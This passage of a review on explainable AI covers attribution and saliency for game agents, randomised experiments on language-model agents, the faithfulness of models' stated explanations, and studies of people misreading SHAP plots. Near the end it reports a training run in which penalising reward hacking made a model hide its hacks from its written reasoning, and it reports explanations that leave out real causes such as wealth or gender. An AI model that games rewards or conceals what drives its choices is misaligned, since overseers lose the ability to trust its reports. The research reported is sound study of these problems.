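Beechey and colleagues warn that the scores do not reveal causal mechanisms, and one of their own mistakes supports the warning. In a taxi example in their 2023 paper, they accidentally swapped the scores for the taxi's two coordinates and then gave a plausible reason for the swapped result. They corrected this in their 2025 paper and noted that their original reasoning had considered only some of the possible combinations of features.

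### The cost of SVERL and a faster version

Computing an exact SVERL explanation requires checking every subset of features and, for each subset, potentially every state. The largest game that Beechey and colleagues explained was a small version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. Sixteen squares have 65,536 subsets, so one explanation could involve up to about 11 billion combinations of subset and state. Outcome scores take even more computation, because the return has to be recalculated for each subset.

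Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores. Their method, FastSVERL, has two stages for behaviour:

1. Show a network states with some features hidden and train it to predict the probability of each action. Several states may look the same with those features hidden, so the best prediction is the average over them, which is the quantity SVERL needs.
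2. Train another network to output the Shapley values for any state, using the first network's predictions.

Calculating the outcome scores requires one more network, trained to predict the return of an agent that acts on partial knowledge in one state and acts normally in all others.

In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01, so typical errors could still be as large as 0.1. The method also ran on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, where training took about as many steps as on a version with 24 features.

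Nobody can calculate the exact scores for games of that size, so the accuracy of the estimated scores is unknown. The second network's training error was low, but this shows only that it matched the first network, which may be wrong. In one example the scores looked sensible, because recent guesses had the most influence and empty rows had none. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing each of the first network's predictions with one matching state chosen at random. In the small game, this halved the training time and gave more accurate scores.

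### How saliency changes during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured saliency throughout training instead of on a few screens from a finished agent. They added up the saliency of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and calculated each object's share. Their main saliency method passes the network's output back through its layers, dividing it among the neurons at each step. They repeated the main game results with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation.

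Researchers compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents per algorithm. In Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle early in training, before the agents' results improved much. The bricks' share of saliency then rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past play, but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO, which have no such store.

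The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely at times during training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the normal game, so this weakness could not be predicted from its scores there.

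Here saliency correctly indicated which agents depended on the bricks' appearance. The 40 agents use algorithms from only two groups, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem. Learning from stored play could both raise the saliency of the bricks and make agents worse at handling new colours, without one causing the other.

These results are compatible with the Amidar test. In both games, changing an object that the maps highlighted hurt the agent. The Amidar maps failed at the harder task of tracking how much harm each change would do.

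### Agents that relied on incidental features

Agents can also learn shortcuts, such as relying on the score display in Amidar. Beylier and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by designing environments in which they controlled what earned a reward.

In one version of the table-tennis game Pong, researchers added a second ball that earned no reward when hit. Saliency maps for trained agents still gave this ball some weight. The researchers then gave 20 agents 100 trials each in which they could reach one ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the useful ball but sometimes chased the useless one. When hitting the second ball did earn a reward, both saliency and choices shifted towards it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, so they had not simply learned to follow a colour.

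In another environment, a simulated arm with 26 muscles had to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a screen. The buttons never moved, so an agent could memorise their positions and rely on signals from its joints. Joint and muscle signals had a larger share of saliency than vision, which is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, the buttons' share of saliency was higher.

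This is weaker evidence of memorising than a direct test, such as moving the buttons for the original agents and counting the misses. The researchers report only on agents trained with moving buttons. Those agents averaged only −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the originals, so the difference in saliency may partly reflect how little they had learned.

None of these tests found an incidental feature that an agent relied on but the maps left out. Most could not have found one, because the researchers began with features that the maps had highlighted. Changing the colours of the score display and wall in Breakout was a better check, since the A2C and PPO agents might have relied on these features without the maps showing it. The check found no effect, but an agent could still have used the number displayed, as the agent in Amidar seems to have done.

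### Beyond Atari and grid worlds

A saliency map can mislead researchers about an agent even in a simple game that they can replay and edit, so it can also mislead them in more complex settings. The specific figures from these games are less likely to apply elsewhere. Memorising works unusually well in Amidar because the game follows a fixed course, and it would work poorly in an environment that varies from one run to the next. The saliency shares also depended on the learning algorithm and the reward, even when the game looked the same.

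Testing an agent by changing its environment can work wherever someone controls that environment, including in driving or robotics simulators. Atrey and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other agents that act on images. They don't expect repeated changes to work well on agents with memory, because those agents may remember earlier changes. A researcher who can't access the environment's stored state can sometimes edit the image to match what the environment would have shown, but this takes more work.

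The scoring methods also have limits. Beylier and colleagues have to label the objects in advance, which is difficult for features such as the distance between two cars or how fast they approach each other. To use SVERL, a researcher needs to know how often an agent visits each state. The researcher can count this exactly in a grid of four squares, but a robot with continuous sensor readings may never be in the same state twice, so its past experience gives only a sparse sample of the states that SVERL averages over.

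## Language-model agents tested by randomised changes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as opening a web page or putting a product in a shopping cart. The model reads its surroundings as text, so a researcher can change one price or sentence, leave the rest alone and run the agent again. Repeating this many times shows how much a feature affects the agent's choices, and it doesn't require the baseline or value function that attribution needs. This method is a practical form of the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommended, and it works even when the model's owner keeps the weights secret.

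### A small example

Suppose an agent must buy one of two kettles. Before each run, the researcher flips two coins. One decides whether the first kettle costs less than the second or the same, and the other decides whether its page has a "best seller" label. After 400 runs, 100 for each combination, the agent has chosen the first kettle this often:

| | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Same price | 50% | 85% |
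| Lower price | 75% | 90% |

The main effect of a feature is the average change it makes across the settings of the other feature:

price: ½ × [(75 − 50) + (90 − 85)] = 15 percentage points

label: ½ × [(85 − 50) + (90 − 75)] = 25 percentage points

The interaction is the difference between the price effect with the label and the price effect without it:

(90 − 85) − (75 − 50) = −20 percentage points

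A lower price adds 25 points when there is no label but 5 when there is one, so the average of 15 is wrong for both kinds of page. With two features, the main effects equal the Shapley values of the choice rate when the baseline is the unlabelled kettle at the same price. Here, all four rates come from pages the agent could see in a real shop.

The coin flips prevent confounding but don't remove sampling error. In this example, that error is about ±8 points for each main effect and ±16 for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs.

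### Price, ratings and nudges in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 language models in a mock online shop. Their software rewrites each web page just before the agent sees it. The agent starts with two product pages open and an instruction to add the better product to the cart. The products are in the same category, their approval ratings differ by at most ten percentage points, and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more.

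The researchers also tested nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer a choice without removing any options. They wrote ten short texts, such as "This product is a best seller!", and tested each text on 50 product pairs. Each pair was shown three times, with the text on the first product, on the second and on neither, for a total of 1,500 runs per model. They then repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making those pairs' prices equal too.

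The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the agent chose a product.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20* | 37 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1* | 10 |
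| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3* | −1* | 1* | 1* | 0* |
| People | 5* | 9* | – | 10 | – |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

For 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chances of being chosen by between 34 and 81 points. GPT-4.1 Nano's choices depended almost entirely on order, and being viewed first raised a product's chances by 89 points. All of these models have since been superseded, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

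The evidence is strongest for nudges, because the researchers inserted them. The products already differed in rating and price, and a higher-rated product may also have a better description. When the researchers edited the pages to make prices equal, the products that had been cheaper no longer had a significant advantage with any model, so the agents had been responding to the price itself. The researchers didn't edit ratings in the same way, so part of the rating effect may come from something else on the page.

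In the experiment, the effect of a nudge also depended on price. Making prices equal on the same pairs of products raised the effect on GPT-5 from 22 points to 53. Cherep and colleagues infer that many agents follow a rough order of priority, with ratings first, then price, then nudges. Which product was cheaper mattered more than the size of the price gap, because a product gained little from further cuts once it was clearly cheaper.

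Some of these responses are reasonable. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which offers a real saving, had the second-largest effect of the ten texts, after a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. The agents also responded to instructions about the user. When the researchers told six of the models that the user distrusted expert recommendations, the effect of expert endorsements nearly vanished. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents almost always followed them.

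The comparison with people can mislead because the table averages across 30 participants, who made 50 choices each. If some people prefer cheap products and others take a low price as a sign of poor quality, the average effect will be small even though price matters to everyone.

### Strong responses are not always mistakes

An earlier study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), used a game in which some choices are objectively better than others. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and players spend points to reveal them. In some rounds, the game offers the basket with the most prizes as the default.

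People chose that basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time. But this worked well for them, as all three earned about 180 points per game when there was a default, compared with 175 for people and a maximum of about 184.

Other nudges hurt the models' performance. In some rounds, the game began by suggesting a randomly chosen basket. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the eight models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With suggestions, people earned 172, but none of the models earned more than 159.

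The paper's title overstates how general the pattern is. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it less often than people did. When the game made one row of information cheaper to reveal, most of the models were less likely than people to start with that row. How strongly a feature influences an agent is therefore a separate question from whether the agent would do better to ignore it.

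### The same problem with a different story

Researchers can also keep the decision problem fixed and change the story around it. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games, one about a disease outbreak, one about a computer fault and one about a diamond theft. Each has four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move. The researchers gave the agents ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "sociable", and ran 1,890 sessions with three models.

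The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Agents talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to associations in the models' training text, where medical stories often involve consultation and computer problems involve documentation.

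Two further experiments support this explanation. Before building a fourth game, set in a kitchen, the researchers predicted that it would produce more talking than the average of the first three, and it did. They also replaced the action names with codes, such as "ACTION_BETA" for "talk". In the disease game, the share of talking rose from 31% to 52%, so the word "talk" can't have been the cause.

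The computer game has five characters and the disease game has seven, so agents have fewer chances to talk in the computer game. That difference is too small to explain why talking made up 6% of GPT-4o's actions in the computer game and 29% in the disease game. Useful information may also be in different places in the two games. Agents that read more in the computer game succeeded more often, so some of their extra reading may have been sensible.

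The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on which stories and personalities the researchers chose, because three very different stories will explain more variation than ten mild descriptions of personality. Within a single game, success rates could still range from 0% to 100% depending on personality.

### Changing one fact at a time

A minimal pair is two versions of a situation that differ in one detail. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, used minimal pairs to test fast models that choose from a list of actions without writing reasoning. For each situation, they made one edit that should change the correct action and another that should not. They also asked the models factual questions about the edited situation. An agent that responds to the right features should change its action after the first edit, keep it after the second and answer the questions correctly.

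In a simulated household, three of the better models changed their action after 91% to 96% of the relevant edits. Most models kept the same action after about 90% of the irrelevant edits.

The results were much worse for customer service, where the researchers changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four strong models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. The best model, Eikos-27B, changed its action in 72%. There were only 83 matched cases, so each figure is uncertain by about ten points, but the gap between how often the four models answered correctly and how often they changed their action is far larger.

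An agent can therefore report a feature accurately without acting on it, so asking it what it has noticed does not show which features drive its decisions.

The way a fact is presented can matter as much as the fact itself. In another test, four facts and a short list of rules determined the correct action. A model called JEV chose correctly 79% of the time when it had to find the facts in a long history, and 100% of the time when it saw only a plain list of facts. Adding a list of the four relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97%, while adding a list of four irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. With the history alone, the reasoning model GPT-6.1 did better than JEV, choosing correctly 93% of the time.

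### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Most language models can explain their choices in words, and asking for an explanation is much easier than running an experiment. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check those explanations. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

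The method works with concepts, such as the candidates' genders or ages, instead of single words. It compares two quantities for each concept. The first is the concept's causal effect, which measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = average over the alternative values c′ of KL(answers with c′ ‖ original answers)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

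KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

It is zero when the two sets are identical. For gender in the nursing question, the raw percentages give

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

The second quantity, the explanation-implied effect (EE), is the share of the model's explanations, for the original question and the edited ones, that give the concept as a reason. For gender, EE is zero. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in a question. It is high when the model mostly cites the concepts that had the largest effects.

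A second language model does most of the work:

1. It lists the concepts in a question, with the current value of each and some plausible alternatives.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same. Researchers call the result a counterfactual question.
3. The model under test answers the original and each counterfactual question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
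4. The second model judges which concepts each explanation presents as reasons.
5. A statistical model estimates the effects, pooling information from similar concepts in other questions to reduce noise.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. "Undetermined" is one of the possible answers. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
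|---|---|---|
| The tasks the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the model avoid judging people whose social group is stated, and that its explanations do not disclose this. They also found explanations that did not disclose social bias, as in the nursing example.

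The explanations were less faithful on medical exam questions than on questions about social bias.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

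The oldest model has the highest scores, but each score is based on 30 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. On the social bias questions, the ranges are 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. Scores for single questions are even less certain, because many questions contain only a few concepts. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on the bake-sale question, with a range from −0.92 to 0.28. The table of concepts is more informative than the score, because it shows which reason is missing.

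Explanations matched behaviour better in the online shop. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read the shopping agents' written reasoning and note which features they mentioned. Overall, the features the agents mentioned most also had the largest measured effects. This is weak evidence that any single explanation is correct, partly because the instructions told agents to write down useful information about each product. Price and ratings are also acceptable reasons to give for a purchase, whereas training to avoid bias could discourage a model from mentioning gender or wealth.

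### When training changes what a model mentions

Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

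- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the words associated with hacking would have wrongly concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

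In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The result is still a strong reason not to treat a feature's absence from a model's reasoning as proof that it had no influence, especially if training has penalised mentioning it.

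### Cost, realism and scope

Experiments on agents can require a lot of computation. The shopping study used more than 80,000 runs and about 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 31,000 tokens per run. The computation required also grows with the number of features. Researchers can estimate ten main effects without running every combination of features, but ten features also have 45 possible interactions between pairs, and each interaction takes more data to estimate than a main effect.

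An edit may also change more than the researcher intended. Matton and colleagues found occasional errors in the questions that their second model rewrote. Their method can also fail when concepts are related. If an edit removes a patient's sex but the question still mentions her pregnancy, the model can infer her sex, which will then seem to have no effect. Other edits produce unlikely situations, such as a poorly rated product with a glowing expert endorsement.

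Some models' choices change even when the researcher changes nothing. Li and colleagues gave JEV the same 2,783 decisions twice, five days apart, and about 4% of its choices differed. If a researcher tests the original pages one week and the edited pages the next, a difference of that size may have nothing to do with the edit. Running both versions in random order over the same period avoids this problem.

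The measured effects apply to the model, instructions and setting that the researchers tested. A sentence about the user's preferences almost removed the effect of expert endorsements, and a new story changed how agents investigated the same kind of problem. The shopping agents began with both product pages open. An agent that has to search a large shop may never open the page with the "best seller" label, so the label could have no effect there even if it had a large one in the experiment.

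## How people read explanations

A reader can draw a wrong conclusion from an accurate score by misunderstanding what it measures. Evidence on how often this happens comes from reviews of published papers and from experiments in which people answer questions about explanations they have read.

### Scores in business research

Wang and colleagues, who tested SHAP and LIME on 81 simulated datasets, also reviewed how researchers use the two tools. They collected business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and checked by hand which had used them to explain a model. Most had not, and in one version of the review, only 150 of more than 700 papers from 2018 to 2024 had.

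The main result comes from the version with 181 papers, in which the researchers checked whether each paper used the scores only to describe its model or also to draw conclusions about the data. Across all journals, 42.5% of the papers drew such conclusions, compared with 16.1% in leading journals.

The two uses can look almost alike in writing, although "the model relies heavily on complaints" is a claim about a model and "complaints drive customers away" is a claim about customers. The papers that Wang and colleagues criticise treat a feature's score as its marginal effect, meaning how much the outcome would change if the feature did. The review quotes the phrase "alternative to OLS", which refers to ordinary least squares, the standard regression method in business research. OLS coefficients also need causal assumptions to be read as effects, but they come with standard errors and well-established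 advice about which variables to control for.

Some of the unsupported conclusions that make up the 42.5% may be true. In the simulations, SHAP's scores usually pointed in the right direction, but readers can't tell from the scores alone which conclusions are true.

### Predictors read as causes in medicine

Medical researchers make a similar mistake with prediction models in general. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 180 observational studies, 30 from top journals in each of six medical fields, starting with the January 2018 issues. It found that 46 of them (26%) mixed up prediction and causation.

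Of the 47 studies that set out to predict, 14 (30%) read predictors as causes, which was the most common mistake. These studies often suggested changing the predictors that a patient could change. One presented a risk score for dementia and reported that a higher body mass index had protective effects, which could lead readers to think that obesity is good for them. Ramspek and colleagues compare this to a model in which taking medication predicts death, even though patients would not live longer if they stopped taking it.

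Training may help. They found that 15% of studies affiliated with an epidemiology department mixed up the two aims, compared with 32% of the rest. They also found slightly fewer mistakes in journals with higher impact factors, and Wang and colleagues likewise found a lower share in leading business journals. Neither comparison shows whether the authors, the reviewers or the choice of topics caused the difference.

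Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, found that 32 of 40 papers on drug-resistant tuberculosis conflated the two. Sixteen of the papers had a clear predictive aim, but only two had a discussion section that kept to prediction. The researchers also describe how, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some people read the results of predictive studies as evidence that smoking protects against infection. This misreading helped start unproductive research into nicotine and may have increased tobacco use.

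| Review | Papers | What counted as a misreading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME | Treating scores as evidence about the data | 42.5% |
| Ramspek and colleagues | 47 medical prediction studies | Treating predictors as causes | 30% |
| Romo and colleagues | 30 tuberculosis papers with a predictive aim or method | Treating predictors as causes | 50% |

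These shares don't show which field is worst, because the definitions differ and one of the reviews covers a single narrow topic. The medical reviews also cover prediction models of all kinds, so they provide little evidence on whether SHAP has made the problem better or worse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a review of fertility research that does address SHAP and LIME, concludes that researchers commonly overinterpret the output, but it gives no count.

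### Papers that include a warning

SHAP's documentation includes the warning by Dillon and colleagues, and some recent medical papers add their own. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which predicts live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high importance score for embryo quality is not evidence that improving embryo quality would change a patient's chances. It also recommends that clinics use its eight chosen predictors to decide which data to collect for prediction. This use is safe because the predictors don't need to affect the outcome.

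The same paper suggests that clinicians use the scores when counselling individual patients, which is riskier. A patient who hears that some factor lowered her predicted chance of a birth will naturally ask what would happen if she changed it, and the score can't be used to answer that. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* warns, under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis", that SHAP does not infer causality.

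*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that readers find it hard not to interpret explanations causally. It warns that doctors may accept an explanation because it confirms what they already believe, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. In Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example, a doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might reject the model on seeing a high score for age. The paper recommends that doctors instead base their trust on how well a model predicts for new patients and whether using it improves decisions.

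### Using scores to decide what to test

Wang and colleagues think attribution is better used in research to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test. Scores can be useful for this even if many are misleading. Suppose a firm has 100 possible causes of customer departures, ten of which are real, and can afford ten experiments. Testing ten causes at random would find one real cause on average. If a SHAP ranking puts four real causes in its top ten, testing those ten would find four. The other six experiments cost money but stop the firm from acting on six false leads.

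This argument holds only if someone runs the experiments. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 46 claims about game-playing agents and found follow-up experiments for three. The follow-up also has to use evidence that does not share the model's errors, which rules out another model trained on the same customer records.

A low score is a poor reason to drop a candidate feature. Sales calls that work through later contact, as in the renewal simulation, could fall outside the top ten and never be tested. A firm can reduce this risk by reserving some of its experiments for features its staff have other reasons to suspect.

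### Data scientists with SHAP plots

Applied researchers may know little about attribution methods, and even professional model builders misread them. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP plots to examine it. The other six examined a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect the curves directly.

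The researchers had deliberately put several faults in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as might happen if someone filled in missing values carelessly. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. The researchers asked about each affected feature and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Fault in the data | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
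|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

Together, the participants noticed 11 of a possible 44 faults, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the dataset and was fully satisfied when they agreed with SHAP. But those averages came from the same altered records that the model used, so they were likely to agree with SHAP whether or not the ages were real.

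The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged plots had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds of respondents rated the model as ready.

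Many respondents made up reasons for what they saw. One decided the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people, since they are more likely to inherit assets. Another found that a rearranged plot made "actual sense". Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction measured, and more than half did not understand them at all. People often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers.

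People who had worked with machine learning for longer were somewhat more accurate at reading the plots and more reluctant to use the model.

The GAM users read their plots more accurately than the SHAP users, but this comparison needs caution because the two tools explained different models and the researchers had a conflict of interest. Five of the six worked at Microsoft, which makes the GAM software in the study, and the sixth began the work as an intern there. The conflict does less to weaken the main finding, that people misread both tools. But the study is six years old, and data scientists may have become more familiar with SHAP since then.

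### Conflicting results from saliency maps

Experiments with images disagree about whether more faithful explanations help people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Morrison and colleagues found that deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Nguyen and colleagues compared real attribution methods and found no relationship between a method's faithfulness score and how well people and the AI classified images together. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output and found no clear link between faithfulness and how well people did. On some of their datasets, people did worse with the more faithful methods.

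One reason for the conflict is that real methods may differ only slightly in faithfulness, while a deliberately wrong explanation is very wrong. Real methods also produce maps that look different, so comparing them can't separate the effect of faithfulness from that of appearance. A faithful map made of scattered dots may help people less than a cruder map with one clear patch. Another reason is that people can often recognise the object in a photograph without a map, so they may do well even if the explanation is useless.

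### Setting the correctness of an explanation

Baer and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. Each line was a random walk with a peak added for class A or a valley added for class B, covering 30 of its 200 points. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys, so the added one was hard to spot without help. A heat map showed people where to look, but they still had to work out which shape indicated which class.

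The researchers used the rule, not a real AI, to assign each class, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight. To make an explanation less correct, they moved the highlighted area sideways without changing its appearance. At 70% correctness, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points were in the right place.

Each person saw explanations at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

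| Correctness of explanations | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 15 percentage points. The researchers could rule out a further loss of ten points or more between 70% and 55%.

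The researchers interpret this pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline would produce much the same pattern. Accuracy fell by about 7 points in the first step and 8 in the second. It was then only 4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall further.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct explanations, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Some people seem to have used only the heat map. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighted areas, not the shape of the line.

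People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With explanations that were 55% correct, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group did barely better than guessing. More accurate participants rated the explanations higher only when they saw fully correct ones, and even then the relationship was modest. A company that asks users whether its explanations are helpful will therefore learn little about whether the explanations are correct.

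The results apply to one simple rule and one type of error. Errors from real attribution methods may be scattered or biased towards certain features, and people may cope with them better or worse than with a shifted highlight. Everyone in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether the worst explanations were harmful or merely useless.

### What a correct prediction shows

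Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of the AI's answers when shown fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues suggest that some of them had learned to use the heat map without working out the AI's rule. Others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since the shape of an abstract line is hard to describe. Either way, a person can predict a model's decisions well and still give colleagues a wrong account of what it responds to.

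Being able to predict a model is also different from understanding its environment. In this experiment, learning to predict the AI meant learning how the environment worked, because the AI always followed the rule that determined the right answer. In the renewal simulation, however, a manager could learn to predict the model's forecasts from the SHAP scores and still wrongly believe that encouraging bug reports keeps customers. Testing how well the manager predicts the model would not reveal this mistake.

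To find out whether explanations help people understand what affects outcomes in the world, researchers would need to ask people what to change, make the change and measure the outcome. This would be easier in a simulation where the process is known. Baer and colleagues propose a related experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation shows that the AI is using a bad rule. Whether they notice would probably depend on what they already know, since a hospital tag on an X-ray is easier to dismiss as a cause than advertising is.

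## Cases from medicine, science and lending

Doctors, mathematicians and lenders have used explainable AI on problems without a built-in answer. How much weight their findings deserve depends on how the findings were checked afterwards.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model was a list of readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, this pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

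Intensive care is a mediator here, because asthma leads to the care and the care lowers the risk. The low predicted risk is therefore accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients this way. But the project's purpose was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit, and a hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores would take away the care that made those scores low. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes a model with this pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

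The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, because they could find its weight for asthma and change it.

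Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from the same project. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and its curves showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspect that these patients get earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit the two curves if further investigation confirmed this. Editing a curve has an advantage over deleting the column and retraining, because a retrained model could learn much the same pattern from a related column, such as wheezing.

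The check in this case was medical knowledge, because an experiment would have to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen asthma patients, which would be unethical. Doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma patients is good evidence for the explanation of the asthma rule. The explanation for chest pain is a reasonable guess by analogy with asthma.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

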